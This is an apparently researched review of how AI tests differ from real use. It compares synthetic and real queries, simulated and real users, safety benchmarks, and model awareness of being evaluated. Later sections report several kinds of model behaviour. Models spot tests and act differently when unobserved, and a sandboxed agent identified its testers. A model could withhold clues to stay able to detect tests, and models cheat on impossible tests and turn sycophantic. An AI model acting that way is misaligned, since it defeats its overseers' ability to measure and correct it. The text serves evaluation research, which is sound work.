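AI developers can make this error too. If a tester tries 50 scenarios a few times each and reports the one in which the model misbehaved most often, the reported rate will probably be too high even for that scenario. Rerunning the scenario many times would correct the figure without any data from real use.

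### Which causes apply to AI models?

People often behave better when they think somebody is watching. Levitt and List describe a dictator game in which 22 of 48 players (46%) gave at least $3 of their $10 under normal conditions. When the researchers could not tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 (16%) gave that much. Levitt and List note that data from two other teams cast doubt on this result.

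Scrutiny can distort results even when participants disagree about what the experimenter wants, although Camerer argued that it could not. The term paper describes a hypothetical game in which nobody wants to give anything, 40% of players think the experimenter expects them to give half the money, and the rest think he expects them to give nothing. If everyone complies, the average gift will be 20% of the money, about the same as in real experiments.

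Something similar may happen with an AI model, because training rewards it for responses that graders like, and it may recognise a test. But developers may also record and monitor real conversations, so the model may be watched in both settings. It therefore matters whether the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently as a result.

The low stakes of laboratory experiments have no close counterpart in tests of models. Even in people, the effect of stakes is uneven. Raising the sum in a dictator game from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40% to 20% in one study, while raising it from $10 to $40 made no perceptible difference in another. A model keeps no money in tests or in deployment. It learns about the stakes from text, and an invented email about a dying patient can read just like a real one. The experiment with the mice suggests a closer parallel, which is that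 a model might act differently if it takes a scenario for fiction, or if a tester asks what it would do instead of giving it the chance to do it.

The results of experiments on people also depend on who volunteers. Slonim and his colleagues, whose work Al-Ubaydli and List describe, invited 892 economics students to a laboratory experiment. Students with less income, more free time, more interest in economics and a habit of volunteering were more likely to come, and the researchers estimated that such students could be over-represented by more than two to one. The effect on measured generosity is unclear. In another study that Levitt and List cite, students who took part during a class gave more than students who had volunteered.

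Developers face this problem with users rather than with the model. They can test the model they intend to release, but the users whose conversations they are allowed to study can differ from other users.

The choice of situations has the most direct counterpart in alignment testing, where a honeypot is as unusual an environment as the dictator game. In that game, people divide money they have not earned, and they give away much less when they have had to work for it. List argued in *Field Experiments* that for many laboratory games a representative environment matters more than representative people, which is close to Brunswik's position.

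The purpose of the dictator game is also obvious, since players can only give or keep. When experimenters disguise the aim, people give less. Many honeypots have the same weakness, because the whole story leads to a single temptation. In a real coding session, an exposed password would be one detail among hundreds of files. Testers can reduce this difference by placing the temptation in a long, ordinary task.

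A honeypot may exaggerate how often a model misbehaves in everyday use. It may also understate how often the model would misbehave if the same opportunity really arose, because the model may have recognised the test and behaved well.

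## How do synthetic prompts and simulated users differ from real ones?

Researchers have compared model-written questions with real ones, and simulated users with real people, mostly in tests of search systems, customer service and medical advice. Model-written questions tend to be longer and more complete than real ones, and to cover topics in different proportions. Simulated users tend to be more polite and forthcoming than real people. Systems usually score better when tested with model-written questions or simulated users.

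### Questions for a university chatbot

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared two sets of questions for a Warsaw University of Technology chatbot that tells students about timetables, scholarships and administrative rules. The chatbot uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a language model writes the answer using the best matches from a document search. For the synthetic set, Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. For the real set, the researchers asked students what they had recently needed to know about their studies, and 89 students supplied 322 different questions.

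| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Number of pages that hold the answers | 165 | 53 |
| Share of questions answered by the top three pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Questions with no single page that answers them | 0% | 49% |
| Search success | 0.82–0.90 | 0.53–0.55 |

Search success is the share of questions for which the right page was among the first five results. The ranges cover three versions of the search system. For the students, the page counts and search success come from the 165 questions that had an answer page.

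The number of pages exaggerates the difference, because a set of 1,851 questions will draw on more pages than a set of 165. How heavily the questions concentrate on one page is a fairer comparison. The academic calendar page alone answered 25.3% of the students' answerable questions, while the most-used page in the generated set answered 5.5%.

Almost half of the students' questions had no page that answered them, because they depended on live information or personal circumstances, or were too vague to match to one document. A generator that starts from a document produces only questions that the document can answer, so the synthetic questions could not test whether the chatbot would say when it couldn't answer, which matters for honesty as well as usefulness.

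The search systems did well on real questions partly because many of those questions called for the same few pages. A rule that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 0.545 on the real questions, as high as the best of the three systems, and 0.233 on the generated ones. Nobody knows which pages will be requested most before students start asking, but the rule's score on the real questions shows that the search may have contributed little.

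The synthetic set also made one system look better than it did on students' questions. One version matched questions to pages by meaning, and a hybrid version also matched exact keywords. On generated questions, the hybrid scored 0.896 and the meaning-only version 0.849. On students' questions, the hybrid scored 0.527 and the meaning-only version 0.545, and the hybrid took 2.70 seconds per question instead of 1.57. Kucia and Gawlik call this an inversion of the ranking, but the difference on students' questions amounts to three questions out of 165, so it is safer to conclude that the hybrid lost its apparent advantage and was still slower.

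### Why more generated questions did not help

Enlarging a synthetic set may not make it resemble real use. To check, Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random subsets of 165 generated questions and compared each with the full set. They measured differences in topics by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical mixtures and 1 bit for mixtures with nothing in common. The subsets differed from the full synthetic set by 0.016 bits on average, while the full set differed from the students' questions by 0.203 bits. The hybrid system's search success averaged 0.896 in the subsets and never fell below 0.824, compared with 0.527 on the students' questions.

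A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate on the generator's mix of questions, but it doesn't bring that mix closer to real use. In Warsaw, 165 generated questions covered 93% of the topics in the full set. Generating more mainly spread the questions over more pages.

Reweighting can partly correct the mix of topics. Class schedules made up 27.0% of students' questions and 8.3% of generated ones, so a developer could count each generated question about schedules roughly three times. But reweighting can't correct for topics the generator missed entirely, such as the academic calendar, which made up 7.5% of students' questions.

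Students also phrased their questions differently within each topic. A generated question might ask which administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote things like "Timetable?". Search success was lower for students' questions in six of the seven largest topics that both sets covered. The exception was class schedules, where a student's keyword easily matched the main schedule page. Correcting the mix of topics would therefore have removed only part of the gap in search success.

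The students' questions are an imperfect sample of real use because they were written before the students had access to the chatbot. People may write more briefly in a survey than when they want an answer, and 322 questions from 89 people carry less information than one question each from 322 people. The researchers also used the generator's default settings, and more careful instructions might have produced shorter questions.

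### Searches in an encyclopedia

Records of actual use avoid the doubts about surveys. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared 1,000 queries from the logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles, with 1,000 queries that GPT-5.2 generated from the articles. It also compared the logged queries with two rewrites of the generated ones, one as keywords and one as natural questions.

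| | Real queries | Generated by GPT-5.2 | Rewritten as keywords | Rewritten as questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 5.5 | 19 | 6 | 14 |
| Keyword-style | 40.4% | 39.7% | 94.8% | 4.8% |
| Well-formed | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |
| Single word | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Real queries differed most clearly from GPT-5.2's original queries in length and in the share that were well-formed. GPT-5.2 had seen real queries as examples of style but still wrote queries more than three times as long. Real users often typed a bare topic, such as the Danish for "human anatomy", but the share of keyword-style queries was almost the same in both sets (40.4% for real users). Developers can train generators to imitate real prompts.

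Hussain and Nielbo estimated how often the encyclopedia's search needed help from a language model. In one method, the model writes a hypothetical answer and the system searches for articles that resemble it, which takes much longer than an ordinary search. They report that the estimated share of queries needing such help was more than 90% with synthetic queries and 27.8% with real ones.

That contrast is too strong, because the two figures measure different things. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which ordinary search found no documents. In the synthetic sets, ordinary search found documents for about 62% to 79% of queries, so it found none for about 21% to 38%. It is better to compare how much the hypothetical answer raised the share of queries with documents, which was 14.2 percentage points for real queries and 32.9 for the synthetic keyword queries. Those keyword queries were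 about as short as the real ones, so matching the length was not enough to make them behave like real queries.

The Danish and Polish results also differ on whether keyword matching helps. It did not improve search for students' short questions in Warsaw, but it raised the share of real Danish encyclopedia queries with documents from 62.6% to 72.2%. This may be because a query like "human anatomy" is close to the title of an article, while many university pages might mention a timetable. A developer who knows only that synthetic prompts are too long therefore cannot tell which search system those prompts will favour.

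Synthetic queries sometimes preserve the ranking of systems better than their scores. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) examined a collection of 51 real and 31 synthetic queries on which research groups had tested many search systems. Systems generally scored higher on the synthetic queries, but their order was moderately to highly similar on both sets. Systems built on GPT-4 had an advantage, though, when GPT-4 generated the queries or did the grading.

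Rahmani and colleagues estimated that replacing human graders with GPT-4 raised a system's score more than using queries written by GPT-4 did. The change of grader added about 0.21 and the synthetic queries about 0.06, on a common measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. A developer who replaces synthetic prompts with real ones but keeps an LLM judge may therefore leave the larger error in place.

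### Diversity and difficulty

A representative sample of real users can be monotonous, which is a common complaint about synthetic prompts. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a language model list what conversations revealed about each user, such as a profession or a preference for bullet points, and measured how much the lists differed from user to user. Users drawn uniformly from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, scored 0.656, while three synthetic datasets scored 0.649, 0.689 and 0.706. Many of the real users talked only about coding, or had used the chatbot too little to reveal much about themselves.

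The researchers filtered WildChat and chose users for their diversity, and the resulting subset scored 0.737, higher than any of the synthetic sets. This shows that real data contains a great deal of variety, but choosing users this way meant the subset was no longer a representative sample. In Warsaw, the generated questions were spread more evenly over topics than the real ones, which was part of why the generated questions were unrepresentative.

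However, the real conversations were harder to interpret. Human annotators judged 22% more of the model's inferences about users to be problematic in real conversations than in synthetic ones. Typically the model had generalised too far, for example by concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. Annotators agreed only modestly, so the exact figure is uncertain. Synthetic users are easier to interpret, probably because their creators gave them traits for a model to find.

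Developers often don't want their training data to match the frequencies of real requests. In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with 1.92 million conversations from existing datasets, most of them collected from people. They grouped similar requests, kept one from each group, and did other cleaning, which left 690,000. A language model then scored each request on seven criteria of quality and difficulty, and only the 29,000 with full marks were used as examples for generating a million new instructions from web documents.

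Keeping one request from each group deliberately removes information about frequency, so a request that ten thousand people made counts the same as one that a single person made. This can be sensible in training, just as a mathematics teacher doesn't set problems in proportion to how often they arise in adult life. A model trained on the million instructions did well on several standard benchmarks. But a failure rate measured on such a set would be a poor estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

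### Simulated customers

A simulated user has more chances to depart from real behaviour in a conversation than in a single prompt, because each message affects the next. Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), a test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays a customer and follows written instructions, such as to return an air purifier. The agent can look up and change records, and it succeeds if the database ends in the expected state.

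Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with people. They recruited 451 Americans to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers compared the customers' behaviour on four dimensions:

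- *Communication style* covers length, politeness and variation in the messages.
- *Information pattern* is how much the customer reveals, and how early.
- *Clarification* covers questions, doubts and expressions of certainty.
- *Error reaction* covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

The differences were often large. The table gives one or two measures from each dimension, with a simulator for comparison.

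| Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers, email addresses and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In the air purifier task, the agent asked for a name and postcode, plus an order number if the customer had one. The person typed only the name and postcode. GPT-4o gave both in a full sentence and added that it did not remember the order number. It completed the return in three turns, while the person needed eight. In another task, an agent pulled up the wrong booking. The person curtly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

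Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into an index from 0 to 100. For a measure with value M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

The score is 100 if the two values are equal. GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The index averages the scores within each dimension, then takes the mean of those four averages and two further scores. One measures how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The other measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the service match people's ratings.

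The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing groups of people with one another gave a score of 92.7, which is a realistic ceiling. DeepSeek came close to people in its reactions to errors (87.6 against 93.5) but not in communication style (45.1 against 87.4). The index compares averages, so it could miss some differences in variety. For example, a simulator that is always moderately polite can have the same average as a mix of curt and effusive customers.

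The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The failure rate was therefore 22.2% with that simulator and 36.4% with people, so testing with the simulator would miss about four in ten failures.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher rates to the simulators' cooperation. A customer who supplies every detail at the start and stays calm after a mistake leaves the agent with less to work out. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by varying cooperation alone. Four models fine-tuned to behave like users or other people gave success rates below the human one. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions, since their behaviour was not especially lifelike. A simulator can therefore make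 an agent look worse than it is, and one that matched the human rate of 63.6% might do so without behaving like real users.

Telling a simulator to act more like a person had mixed results. On 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

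The human figures also have weaknesses. Paid participants playing customers have no refund at stake, so they may be more patient or less persistent than real customers. The researchers also used a language model to screen out careless role-playing. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted, so the screening may have removed some natural but untidy behaviour. The database check is a poor guide to whether customers get what they want. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded.

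*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of the shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent. It included three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With the US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs.

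Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators make hard tasks look harder and moderate tasks look easier than they are. But part of the pattern on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. An agent with a true success rate of 30.8% would still fail five times in a row about 16% of the time, so some tasks probably landed in the hardest group by chance. Running the simulator again on the chosen tasks would show how much of the gap remains.

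The choice of simulator also affected the results. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who tested two versions of an agent with different simulators could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

An average over all users can hide which groups are badly served. The way the researchers chose the tasks made the simulated success rate average 50% across the six levels. The real rate was 50.6% for American speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the simulator was about right on average for the first group and overestimated success by about 11 points for the second. Differences between the four countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

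### Simulated patients

The largest gaps come from a randomised experiment on medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of everyday medical situations. Participants had to say which conditions might be relevant and choose a course of action on a five-point scale, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

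The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used the models were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and were worse at naming relevant conditions. A developer who had tested the models without users would have expected them to help a lot.

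In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations with people, compared with 94.9% when given the full scenario. Users often left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Even when a model suggested a correct condition, many users did not act on it. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and the conditions users chose were not much more likely to be correct.

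Simulated patients reproduced some of this loss, since they named a relevant condition much less often than the models did alone. But their answers to the same scenario varied far less than real people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, simulated patients chose the right course of action in either all ten attempts or none.

The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 percentage points higher on choosing a course of action, people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, and the simulated patients' all-or-nothing results would weaken the relationship for choosing a course of action in any case. Even so, a developer could not have used the simulation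 to find the scenarios that most needed work.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The simulated patients had only a short instruction to speak as a patient without medical knowledge. The participants were reading about symptoms they did not have, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or less clearly. The experiment therefore measures the gap between simulated users and experimental participants, not real patients.

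### Harmful and distressed requests

Most of this evidence measures usefulness, not alignment. When a chatbot can't find the academic calendar or an agent fails to process a refund, the cause is usually incompetence rather than misalignment. Real users' messages would presumably differ from synthetic ones in safety tests too, but the differences could either increase or reduce misbehaviour. A model that tends to flatter people might give in to an angry customer but stand firm with a polite simulated one. A model might also refuse an explicit benchmark request but miss the same intent in a real user's vague request.

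A direct test would take harmful requests from a benchmark and from real logs, give both to the same model and grade the replies in the same way. If the grading differed, any difference between the two sets of requests would be hard to interpret. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports that ForbiddenQuestions, a set of prompts that a model should refuse, produced an unsafe rate of 97.4% with its own grading method. With the methods of four other benchmarks, the rate on the same prompts ranged from about 12% to 45%.

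Some safety researchers already use both kinds of prompt. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reports testing a safety-trained model on 313 malicious prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark and 254 harmful prompts from WildChat. But the researchers measured how far the model complied with the benchmark prompts and how often it refused the WildChat prompts, so the difference between the results would not measure the effect of using real requests.

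The closest comparison for people in distress is *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), which studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot, on four published safety tests and in 20,000 randomly sampled conversations with its users. Four of the six authors, including the lead, work for the company that makes Ash.

Ash and six general-purpose models all scored close to 100% on two of the tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish between them. One test used plainly unsafe requests, and the other used attempts to extract information about methods of suicide over several messages. But on a third test, which covered self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, Ash gave potentially harmful answers 6.2% of the time, and the other models between 18% and 52%.

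In the real conversations, the researchers looked for users at risk of suicide or self-harm who had received no crisis information, such as a hotline number. An LLM judge flagged 800 conversations. Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught 456 of them, and clinicians confirmed a risk in 80 of the rest. The chatbot had given crisis information in 77 of those 80. The three failures all involved self-harm.

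These results do not show whether the published tests predict failures in real use, because the tests measured harmful or overly direct answers, while the review of real conversations measured whether users received crisis information. The researchers ran the general-purpose models only on the tests, so nobody knows whether Ash's advantage would hold in real conversations.

The real conversations did contain language that a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user set up a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how strong the urge was. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not flag the messages. Understanding them depends on remembering how the user set up the code earlier in the conversation, which a single-prompt test cannot check.

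To estimate how many cases the LLM judge had missed, clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random. Six of them involved suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot had provided crisis information in all six. Stamatis and colleagues calculate, with 95% confidence, that the chatbot fails to provide this information when it is needed in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But most conversations involve no such risk, so they cannot produce this failure. Among conversations that do involve suicide or self-harm, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 46%.

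A random sample contains so few crises that simulated users remain an attractive way to test how a chatbot handles a crisis. *SimAI* (2026) built simulated patients from maps of how thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations trigger one another. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed these patients and rated their conversation more authentic than that of other simulated patients. Tests with them then revealed safety failures in long conversations with vulnerable users. The ratings are evidence that the simulated patients resemble real patients talking to a clinician, but people may write differently to a chatbot.

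## Can models tell constructed situations from real use, and does it change what they do?

A test can cover the right topics in the right proportions and still give the wrong failure rate if the model recognises it as a test. *Evaluation awareness* means either a model's ability to recognise a test or its stated belief that it is in one.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations where it doesn't suspect a test, and never where it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of test conversations and 5% of real ones, it will misbehave in 0.2% of test conversations and 1.9% of real ones. The tests understate the real rate almost tenfold, even though users and testers make the same requests. A developer who knew which tests the model had suspected could discard them and find the 2% rate in the rest. But the model may not write its suspicions down, and if it suspected every test, there would be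 none left to analyse.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in real use. A model that believes the people in a scenario are simulated may do things to them that it would not do to real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks the belief that the environment is simulated separately from the belief that the tester wants to check the model's alignment. A model in a hacking exercise may correctly believe that the network is simulated without guessing that anyone is checking how it treats outsiders.

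### How easily GPT-5.2 recognised tests

Williams and colleagues compared real ChatGPT conversations with replayed ones, in which GPT-5.2 wrote a new final reply, and with conventional tests. They used three measures:

- *Detection*: a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the finished conversation and classified it as real use or a test.
- *Stated awareness*: a monitor searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that it was in an alignment test.
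- *Metagaming*: another monitor searched the chain of thought for reasoning about how the model was being overseen.

The conventional tests included alignment tests for scheming (when a model secretly pursues its own goals) and reward hacking (when it gets a good score without doing the task as intended), and ability tests in mathematics, research questions and coding.

| | Detected as a test | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
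|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Ability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

A model that misbehaved only when this detector classified a conversation as real use would pass almost every conventional test, yet it could misbehave in nearly 95% of real conversations. Nothing suggests that GPT-5.2 does this. Detection tests measure whether a model can recognize real use when asked, and it may not make that judgment unprompted while working on a task.

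The detector relied mostly on crude cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real use came largely from people trying out the model's abilities or seeking help with school assignments, whose messages did look like test questions.

Real and replayed conversations match closely partly because only the final reply in a replay is new. The match still shows that the new replies added no obvious giveaway. Stated awareness was rare in both sets, at roughly 54 cases among 299,000 real conversations and 21 among 300,000 replays. When GPT-5.2 reasoned about tests or oversight, that reasoning appeared to influence its decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the replays.

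### How Petri runs an audit

Much of the research on realism uses Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits that Anthropic released in October 2025. As in Anthropic's audits of its own models, one model (the auditor) invents a situation, another (the target) responds and a judge scores the transcript. The auditor starts from a *seed*, a short description of a scenario and of what the auditor should try to find out. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds with each of two auditors for each target, then had three judges score all 362 transcripts.

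Mistakes by the auditor can reveal the test because it invents nearly everything the target sees. Anthropic calls these *environment-driven* cues, and they include contradictory tool results and users who behave implausibly. *Task-driven* cues are features of the scenario itself, such as unusual authority or conflicting goals. Removing one may also remove the temptation the test needs.

Petri 2.0 has a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. Anthropic also edited the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places and making opportunities for bad behaviour subtler. On Claude models, the median reduction in evaluation awareness was 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the new seeds alone and 47.3% with both.

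Those figures measure only the suspicion that models stated, and Anthropic also used stated suspicion to guide its edits. Anthropic expects unstated suspicion to have fallen too, but has no firm evidence of how much.

### Realism win rate

Researchers could ask a model to rate how realistic a transcript looks, but the ratings are unreliable. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. They used a comparison instead. An LLM judge reads an audit transcript and a real one, knowing that one of them comes from a test, and picks the more realistic. The judge repeats this with N real transcripts, and the *realism win rate* is

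number of comparisons in which the judge picks the audit / N.

If the judge picks an audit over 5 of 25 real transcripts, the audit's win rate is 20%. A rate of 50% means the judge does no better than guessing.

### Three attempts at realism

Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), tool definitions and codebases. They tested this on five debugging scenarios in which the target had to make the code pass an impossible test without changing the test. Sonnet 4.5 was both auditor and target, and another copy compared the audits with real sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Over 50 audits, the average win rate in these comparisons rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

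Some of the code closely matched the scenarios, including a real bug in the plotting package Matplotlib. When the library contained less relevant code, the win rate was slightly lower and the auditor was more likely to ignore the library and invent a codebase.

In a companion study, Kissane's group tried to make the user's messages more realistic. Chat models imitate users poorly, so the group used *base models*, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. The group showed them real prompts from WildChat, each paired with a short description, so that they could write a realistic prompt from a new description. It then let Petri's auditor call one of these models during audits for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

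The generator raised the opening message's win rate from 23% to 47%, but whole audits looked no more realistic than before. The judge's reasoning helps explain why. Unrealistic user behaviour came up in 21% of comparisons without the generator and 7% with it, but the harmful subject matter still came up, as did the overly neat story, when real people in a crisis seldom escalate in orderly steps.

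The judge also cited harmful subject matter when it mislabeled real conversations as tests, but it rarely cited a neat story in those cases. Neat stories are therefore a fault in the tests that auditors could correct, while harmful subjects also occur in real use.

A third approach, *critique refinement*, uses the target model to help improve its own test. The auditor drafts its next move and shows it to a copy of the target, which points out what looks unrealistic. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy picks the more realistic version. Researchers can repeat this over several rounds or run several lines of revision in parallel.

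Critique refinement roughly tripled win rates for audits of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and halved stated awareness. The researchers also placed targets in a real coding harness, the software that gives a coding agent its instructions, tools and automatic reminders. Combining the two methods gave the highest win rate for each of the five models they tested on coding audits, but the rates stayed below 50%.

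Each further improvement of similar size takes several times as much computing as the last. Improvement also depends on honest feedback, because a model trying to keep its ability to recognise tests could leave the most useful clues out of its criticism.

Williams and colleagues came closer to 50% by starting from real coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. A new model finished each session while another model simulated the results of its tool calls. The simulator's win rate was 11.6% when it had little information to work from, and 49.5% when it had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services.

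That figure is not directly comparable with Petri's, because the judge saw two endings to the same real session and so could not use the scenario to tell them apart. The experiment does show that simulated tools can be convincing when the rest of the situation is real.

### When the scenario gives the test away

Kissane and colleagues also tried their library on a scenario in which a coding agent learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. The win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the seed to make the story more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten seed raised it only to 19.3%. The shutdown story itself was the main obstacle, since the library consistently made audits more realistic on harmless programming tasks.

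These comparisons used 30 real transcripts: ten coding sessions, ten WildChat conversations with harmful requests, and ten WildChat conversations with users in vulnerable or unusual situations. When Sonnet 4.5 compared the real transcripts with one another, it tended to mistake the harmful conversations for tests. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. In a separate trial, Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 stated a suspicion of being tested about 1% of the time when replying to harmful requests from WildChat.

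Such suspicion is reasonable if harmful requests, like the combined cues in a honeypot, are much more common in tests than in real use. Even a harmful request copied word for word from a real log would then suggest a test.

A test can represent a situation accurately even if the model suspects it is being tested. If a model is as suspicious of a real request for help with a crime as it is of the same request in a test, it may respond to both in the same way. Suspicion distorts the results when it differs between the test and real use, so a high detection rate alone does not show how misleading a test is. Developers would need to compare test scenarios with real conversations of the same kind, but they may have very few real conversations that involve a threatened shutdown.

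However carefully developers copy the details of real use, a test will still differ from it, because they have to keep the test harmless, whereas a useful agent in real use has some power to affect the world. A capable model could look for evidence that its actions have real effects. It could behave well until it found an opportunity that no tester would allow, so it would not have to recognise real use every time.

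Technical traces can also reveal a test. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported placing an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Can the win rate be trusted?

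A win rate of 50% can mean either that an audit perfectly imitates real use or that the judge is bad at spotting tests. Researchers examined the metric using ten audits about shutdown and scheming and ten WildChat conversations, and found that the order of the transcripts affected the judge's choice. Sonnet 4.5 picked the audit 30 to 43 percentage points more often when the audit came second, and Claude Opus 4.5 picked it 7 to 9 points more often. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results corrects for this.

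Even after that correction, the win rate depended on the scoring method. When the judges rated each transcript separately from 0 to 10, no audit had a higher average score than any real conversation, which implied a win rate of 0%. In direct comparisons, the win rate was 28% to 45% with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. Much of the apparent realism under Sonnet 4.5 probably came from inconsistent judging.

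The researchers also made audits with the library of real materials. In a trial of 50 comparisons, Opus 4.5 never picked one of these audits, even when the audit was in second position, which is favoured. The scenarios were less plausible than the debugging tasks, so this result does not refute the 32.8% that Kissane and colleagues measured with Sonnet 4.5. But it is a reason to trust the improvement from 4.6%, which was measured with the same judge, more than the 32.8% figure itself.

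The choice of real transcripts also affects the win rate. Kissane and colleagues took their 25 coding sessions from Kissane's own work, which was mostly low-stakes, so a judge could often identify the audit by picking the higher-stakes transcript. The judge also reads a finished transcript, while the target must act partway through. A clue that appears after the target acts can lower the win rate without having affected what the target did.

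### Does realism change behaviour?

Making audits more realistic has had small and inconsistent effects on models' behaviour. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated when they made the impossible tests more realistic. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic versions, but the estimates were very uncertain.

After Anthropic improved Petri, most kinds of misbehaviour occurred at similar rates to before across the ten models it tested. Several models took drastic action that nobody had requested less often. The transcripts suggest this was because some models failed to notice the honeypots, which now appeared later and among ordinary material. A developer who looked only at the scores could mistake the drop for better behaviour.

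Concerning behaviour rose slightly with critique refinement in Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and fell slightly in GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 cooperated more with misuse, and both Claude models became more sycophantic. Other tests of Claude models have also found more misbehaviour when researchers reduced evaluation awareness, while tests of some other models have found less misbehaviour.

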